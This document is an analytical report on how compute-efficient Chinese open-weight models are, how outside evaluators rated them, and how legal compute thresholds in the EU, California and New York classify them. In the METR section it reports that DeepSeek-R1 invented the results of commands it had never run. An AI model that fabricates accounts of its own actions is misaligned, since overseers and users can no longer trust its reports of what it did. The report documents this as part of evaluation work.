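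When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can work out its active parameters but not the number of tokens it was trained on. If we assume 15 to 36 trillion tokens for K3, the highest estimate of its pre-training compute is 2.4 times the lowest. Most of the differences in efficiency between V3, K2 and Qwen3 are about that size, so a test of K3 could detect only a much larger difference. Even that test isn't possible for a model with unpublished weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. When Alibaba announced its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, AsiaOne could describe it only as not far behind K3 in size.

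Missing base models also make multipliers harder to interpret. Alibaba did not release the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, so Moonshot had to compare K2's base model with the older Qwen2.5-72B. An analyst can calculate a multiplier from the scores of Qwen3's chat version, but can't tell how much of it came from pre-training.

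## Were these models as capable as their benchmark scores suggested?

Outside tests confirmed most of the low-compute models' scores in mathematics and science but showed that the models were weaker at long software and cybersecurity tasks. In 2026, open models trailed the best closed models by about 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. The longer lag makes their efficiency look closer to normal. On tests with mostly unpublished tasks, V3 and R1 still seem to have needed about a fifth of the compute expected from normal progress, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about half.

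Every multiplier calculated so far depends on whether benchmark scores reflect what the models can do. If a developer trained a model on the test questions, or on little except similar questions, a compute-based estimate that fell below the model's score may have been closer to its actual capability than the score was.

### Mathematics and stored facts

DeepSeek's own results showed that its models compared better with rivals in mathematics than on factual questions. V3 was about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU and ahead of both in mathematics, but behind both on SimpleQA's factual questions. R1 was slightly ahead of o1 on the AIME mathematics test but well behind it on SimpleQA.

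Factual recall tends to depend on a model's total size and the amount of training text, while developers can raise mathematics scores with little compute by using well-chosen data, distillation or reinforcement learning (RL). A model can often solve a new mathematics problem with methods it has practised on others. But a fact such as an obscure politician's birthplace has to appear in the training text, usually more than once, and the model needs enough parameters to store it along with millions of others.

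DeepSeek's V4 models fit this explanation. Both trained on about twice as many tokens as V3.2. V4-Pro, which has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2, improved far more on factual recall than on MATH. V4-Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as V3.2, and its factual recall hardly improved. DeepSeek changed other things too, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

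### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. The evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The gap between the best US model and the best DeepSeek model was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.

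CAISI (2025) later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2. Some of the main results appear below. R1-0528 is the May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1 is a later version of V3. SMT 2025 is a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, and Cybench and CVE-Bench are sets of hacking tasks.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
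| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

All six models score within 3 points of one another on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5 leads the best Chinese models by more than 33 points on Cybench. An analyst who compared only MMLU-Pro scores would conclude that R1 had nearly caught up with a US model released seven months later.

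CAISI's score for R1 on GPQA's science questions was close to the 71.5% DeepSeek reported, but on SWE-bench Verified it was about half of DeepSeek's 49.2%. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) found the same pattern for V3.1 and blamed CAISI's harness, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. It considers the harness as important to the score as the model. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. If a weak harness lowered every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same, but some models probably lose more than others.

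CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in spring 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows seven of the nine benchmarks, leaving out two more mathematics tests on which all the models scored above 90%.

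| Test | Questions unpublished? | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | no | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | no | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | no | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | no | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | no | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
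| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | yes, though a few outside parties may have seen them | 46 | 63 | 79 |

To combine the tests, CAISI gave each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then chose the values that best fitted all the results and rescaled them so that a rating 400 points higher means ten times the odds of success. V4-Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving, these ratings give Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

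Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three tests account for most of the gap and that each has a weakness. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also argued that simple harnesses underestimate models trained to work in more elaborate ones. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

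The objection about harnesses is reasonable. The objection about the three tests is weaker, because even the weaker models score 90% or more on the mathematics tests and GPQA, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score. However, CAISI isn't disinterested. The US Commerce Secretary used CAISI's 2025 evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates", so results from outside the US government are a useful check.

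### METR's long tasks

METR, a US research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its staff timed human experts on tasks in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, most of which are private. METR ran each model several times on every task and fitted an S-shaped curve relating the model's success to the time a person needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

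METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives R1 a horizon of slightly over 35 minutes on 76 tasks, and V3 slightly under 33. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1 from September 2024, and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On six longer AI research problems, R1 did at best about as well as V3 and GPT-4o, and it needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one.

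These results support V3's reputation more than R1's. On the 76 tasks, most of which DeepSeek could not have seen, V3 beat GPT-4o and came close to o1-preview, which was far ahead of GPT-4o. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME, but its time horizon was only about two minutes longer. The reasoning training that greatly improved R1's competition mathematics hardly helped with these tasks.

R1's failures often had nothing to do with its reasoning. It invented the results of commands it had never run, issued several commands when METR had asked for one, and rarely recovered from mistakes. METR suspected that DeepSeek had done little training for this kind of work and thought that a modest amount might help significantly. CAISI's table supports this, since R1-0528 used about the same total training compute as R1 but scored 19 points higher on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. R1 therefore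 scored low on such tasks partly because it lacked post-training for them, and its scores understate what its base model could support.

METR has published little on later Chinese models. It gave Kimi K2 Thinking a horizon of 58 minutes, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the private benchmark WeirdML. The forum user louismegatron notes in *louismegatron's Shortform* that METR's results on its newer set of tasks include no Chinese models, and argues that a Chinese model could match a leading US model simply by trying each task twice. If the attempts were independent, a 40% chance of success would rise to 64%. The argument is too optimistic, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will usually fail again, and someone still has to recognise which attempt worked.

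### Contamination, targeted training or narrow skill

The evidence for contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, is indirect. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The paper suggests that developers of open models failed to remove all the test questions from their training data, trained specifically for the tests, or both.

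Contamination alone doesn't explain the results. R1 scored 75% on SMT 2025. If those problems date from 2025, as the name suggests, R1 probably never saw them, since DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. V4-Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by about as much on the public hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond (14 points) as on the two unpublished tests (16 and 17 points). Leaked questions would have raised V4-Pro's score on the public test, so something else must have caused the gap there.

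Private tests have biases of their own, and several make open models look worse. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' software may slightly reduce performance. CAISI avoided this by running V4-Pro on its own servers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and closed models have been exposed to some ARC-AGI questions during testing.

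Training aimed at benchmarks can give a model real skill in a narrow area. Developers prefer RL tasks that software can check, and benchmark designers choose similar tasks for the same reason. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on such tasks, and R1 became much better at new competition problems but not much better at METR's tasks. Z.AI says GLM-5.2, its open model from June 2026, is between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it 4 points behind the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 18 points behind on PortBench.

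Kimi K3 shows a similar contrast. In Moonshot's own tests, it was about level with Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, but it trailed the leading US models in a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while they averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, since Moonshot may have copied benchmark-style answers more successfully than the ability to carry out a long plan.

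The evidence best fits the view that these models were good at a narrow range of tasks and that contamination raised their scores somewhat. This view also fits how people used the models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. These are industry analysts' judgements, and "nobody" is surely an exaggeration.

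### The lag in months

*How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five points apart, and measures open models' lag as the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each threshold. R1, for example, reached several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview.

Other organisations use different methods. Epoch AI (2026) compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matches each open model to the closed model that performed most like it on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks.

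| Measure | Models compared with the closed or US frontier | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, since January 2026 | best open models | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | best open models | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | best open models | 8–10 |
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
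| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |

V4-Pro did worse on AISI's main simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was behind the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't adapt its setup to them.

Two other tests that are less vulnerable to memorised answers suggest lags of about seven months. One is Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs, described in its *Open-weight models*. The other is FrontierMath, though that figure comes from a secondary source, AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. AIgazine also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only open Chinese model to solve any of the 48 hardest problems, and it solved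 one.

Sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models* found that it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Brand and Lambert read the ECI data as showing a fairly steady gap of 3–7 months since R1.

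### Converting months into compute

A lag in months doesn't measure efficiency until an analyst knows how much compute each side used. Suppose that the leading companies' training compute grows by a factor of g each year and that algorithmic progress makes each FLOP r times as effective. A model that lags by L months then has less effective compute than the current leaders by a factor of

D = (g × r)^(L/12)

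If the leaders use R times as much training compute as the lagging developer, that developer's efficiency relative to the leaders' current methods is R/D. The next table shows the results if R is 10 and g is 4, the growth rate used earlier for leading US companies.

| Lag | Relative efficiency if r is 3 | Relative efficiency if r is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 4.4 | 3.5 |
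| 8 months | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 months | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have to be about four times as efficient as they are to stay four months behind, but only slightly more efficient to stay eight months behind. Whether it looks exceptional therefore depends largely on the choice of public or private tests to measure its lag.

Estimates of training compute exist for both models in a few pairs. Dividing the ratio of their compute by the saving expected from normal progress shows how much of the difference that progress doesn't explain. The table assumes progress of 6× a year and uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for the low-compute models, except V3 and V4-Pro.

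| Low-compute model | US model with similar results | Test | Compute ratio | Months between releases | Expected saving | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (V3 did better) | METR's tasks | 12 | 7 | 2.8 | over 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | METR's tasks | 10 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ECI | 8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR's tasks | 8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2 |
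| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | CAISI's tests | 7 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 2 |

On published benchmarks, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released about six weeks earlier. With that comparison, the same calculation would leave a factor of 8, so using METR's tasks instead removes about a third of R1's surprise. The drop is larger in the two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the ECI, a Chinese model with an eighth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute matched it three months after its release. On METR's tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking, which used about as much compute as that Chinese model, was on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after more than eight months.

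All five remaining factors are probably within the normal spread between major developers. Based on Mertens and colleagues' results, that spread is up to a factor of 6.4 in either direction for most models. R1's apparent efficiency also depends on which US model it is compared with. R1 did much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's tasks, so comparing the two would make R1 look less efficient, but Anthropic hasn't published that model's training compute.

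The compute figures for the US models are the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI labels its figures for o1 (4 × 10^25 FLOP) and GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) as speculative. The rows for V3 and R1 are based on the o1 figure and on the assumption that GPT-4o and o1-preview used about as much compute. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 with half the compute Epoch AI estimates, V4-Pro's remaining advantage would disappear.

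## How do legal compute thresholds classify these models?

EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 used about a third of that amount, while Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on most benchmarks, used almost four times as much as the threshold. All three models are far below the higher thresholds in California and New York. Among later Chinese open models, Kimi K3 has probably crossed the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute alone is 3% below it.

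Lawmakers set a threshold for training compute and assume that models above it are capable enough to need extra rules. If developers differ in efficiency, two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company with a model above it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties also apply to open models. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. V3 and R1 belong in this lower group.

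The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Developers of models already on the EU market, which would include V3, R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) as well as the original training run. The law applies to any company that has trained or started training such a model. According to the National Law Review, the strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

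New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The version signed in December 2025 covered models that met two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, as well as models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a March 2026 amendment removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause, and adopted California's approach.

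The table compares the earlier 6ND estimates with both levels. R1's figure also includes its RL.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold | Share of the California and New York threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 34% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |
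| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 60% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.9–2.2 × 10^25 | 90–220% | 9–22% |

No model in the table comes near 10^26 FLOP. Even GPT-5 would fall short if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is right. DeepSeek would need about ten times V4-Pro's compute to reach 10^26. If its pre-training compute keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, as it did between V3 and V4-Pro, it will reach that level in early 2029.

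New York's deleted clauses would not have covered DeepSeek's models either. V3's reported cost of $5.6 million was an eighteenth of the threshold in the cost test. The distillation clause applied only to developers who spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers would have cost about $4,000.

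### What the EU total includes

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. An operation counts the same in any number format, so V3's 8-bit operations count in full. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

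| Use of compute | Does it count? | What it means for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes | almost all of V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| RL | yes, under the general rule | probably 1% of V3's total or less for R1-Zero |
| Generating private synthetic data | yes, including discarded samples | about 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the 4.3 billion tokens of training examples that DeepSeek kept |
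| Training a teacher model for distillation | no | R1's training doesn't count towards its Qwen students |
| Exploratory research | no | perhaps two to four times V3's pre-training compute |

The guidelines don't mention RL by name, but the Commission wants developers to count any compute that directly changes a model's parameters, as RL does. The answers that a model writes during RL could also count as private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. None of this changes R1's classification, because lifting V3 over the 10^25 threshold would take about 500 times as much RL as R1-Zero received, assuming R1-Zero's training answers averaged 8,000 tokens.

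The exclusion for teacher models matters more. Generating 60 billion training tokens with a teacher that has 200 billion active parameters takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of V3's total. Distillation could therefore reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold while adding very little to the legal total.

V3's total also leaves out a large amount of research compute. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what engineers learn from it. If Interconnects' guess about DeepSeek's experiments is right, including them would put V3 at 1.0–1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, at or above the threshold. The totals for the other models leave out research too.

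A developer could also misclassify V3 by using the wrong formula. The guidelines give 6 × *total* parameters × tokens as an approximation for some dense models. For V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B used. The correct method for a mixture-of-experts model like V3 is the guidelines' more general one, which multiplies the operations in one full pass by the number of passes.

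### The Chinese models near the threshold

The 6ND rule puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the 10^25 threshold. The rule leaves out part of the attention computation, which added about 14% to V3's total. V4-Pro's attention is more efficient, but the omitted part and post-training together probably take the model over the threshold. DeepSeek could leave out the compute used to train the specialist models it distilled into V4-Pro, since they count as teachers. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer who reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.26 × 10^25.

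Kimi K3 crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold if Moonshot trained its 104 billion active parameters on more than 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't published the token count, but it used 15.5 trillion for K2 and about 30 trillion for K2.5, so K3 is probably above the threshold. The Chinese open models with published parameter and token counts are all below it by the 6ND rule, which estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

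Under another EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers using less than 0.1% of the model's original training compute, yet the resulting model far outscored Alibaba's larger chat model in competition mathematics. A rule based on extra compute would not capture that kind of gain.

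### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the criteria, which include the model's parameter count, training data quality, capabilities and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

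V3 would have been a plausible candidate for designation when it came out in December 2024. The Act's standard is capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and V3 was close to that level at the time. The standard rises as the best models improve, so the case for designating V3 is much weaker in 2026. Meta could likewise argue that Llama 3.1 405B no longer meets the standard, though it would have to supply the evidence.

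Errors are harder for the Commission to correct when a model falls below the threshold, as DeepSeek's models did. A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission and can then contest the classification. If the model is below it, the developer has no duty to notify, so the Commission has to find the model and make the case itself.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the main case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published five months before V3's release. She questioned whether crossing a particular amount of compute changes a model's risk. She concluded that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that people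 overestimate their ability to predict which skills will appear at a given scale.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways to increase capability with little extra training compute. Users can let a model compute for longer on each answer, and developers can distill a stronger model or fine-tune an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. R1 is an example of all three. It reasons at length, DeepSeek used its answers to train much smaller models, and its RL took little compute.

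Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is imperfect. They argue that a threshold should only decide which models get a closer look, and that regulators should then use evaluations of those models to decide what safeguards to require. Training compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it, whereas capability tests need a trained model and are easier to manipulate.

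*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable criteria until governments can evaluate models well. It argues that requiring developers to register their models does little harm, but that restrictions on deployment need a more careful weighing of drawbacks and benefits. This defence works best for models wrongly placed above a threshold, whose developers only have to do some unnecessary paperwork. It doesn't help with a model like V3, which a compute filter would never have selected.

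Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and across the industry it roughly did. Before V3 came out, Qwen2.5-72B, also trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, had matched Llama 3.1 405B on several benchmarks. But a law has to classify individual models, and developers differ in efficiency by far more than a few months of progress. Given the spread that Mertens and colleagues found, models with the capability typical of 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 1.6 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, even ignoring the most extreme 20%. The training compute of V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B falls within that range. Hooker's objection is therefore strong against treating the threshold as a boundary between capable and less capable models, but weaker against using it to find most of the models that need testing.

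Heim and Koessler's view of post-training has held up less well. They doubted that it could let a model skip several generations, and cited estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. R1's gains over V3 were smaller than that on general knowledge but probably much larger in competition mathematics. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. DeepSeek later spent over 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pre-training. As RL uses more compute, the EU and California have good reason to count it.

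One of their suggestions was that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. An EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and every later Chinese model in the table. It would also cover Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-14B, which were well behind the best models of their time.

### Who benefits from greater efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) predicted two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, every developer gets better performance from the same budget, so those with the most compute stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

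DeepSeek's models clearly support the access effect. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 using about a sixth of the estimated training compute. There is also good evidence that the leading developers stayed ahead. OpenAI released o1-preview about four months before R1, and open models were still months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

Pilz and colleagues also expected followers to catch up wherever performance approaches a ceiling. CAISI's results fit this, since Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, where scores had levelled off, but was far behind on hacking tasks.

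They were less accurate about where better methods would come from. They expected efficiency gains to concentrate at the leading companies and spread only through leaks or independent discovery. But DeepSeek developed several new methods with a modest cluster and published them. It also released V3's parameters, so other companies could use the model without training their own.

This affects how long a compute threshold stays useful. Pilz and colleagues argued that overseeing the largest users of compute would address the most severe risks "at least for a time", until the same capabilities spread. Experience with R1 suggests this period may last only a few months.

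### Proposals to revise the thresholds

The Commission can change the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, suggests dynamic thresholds, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere trains its own models, so it has a stake in these rules.

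It is hard to decide whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Suppose the EU wanted to keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the threshold should have fallen to 1.5 × 10^24 by V3's release, low enough to include V3. By October 2026 it would be about 2 × 10^23, which would cover Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. At 6× a year, the October 2026 threshold would be about 1.6 × 10^22, below the compute of GPT-3.

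If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run's compute. This would reduce the number of models to supervise, but V3 would have been even further below the threshold if the largest run used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Leaving the EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP also has a drawback, because it would cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Lowering the threshold to catch efficient models would cover even more. Heim and Koessler considered adjusting for efficiency by measuring each model's "effective compute", but advised regulators against it. Regulators would have to choose a performance test and run it on a finished model, so they couldn't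 make the adjustment before training.
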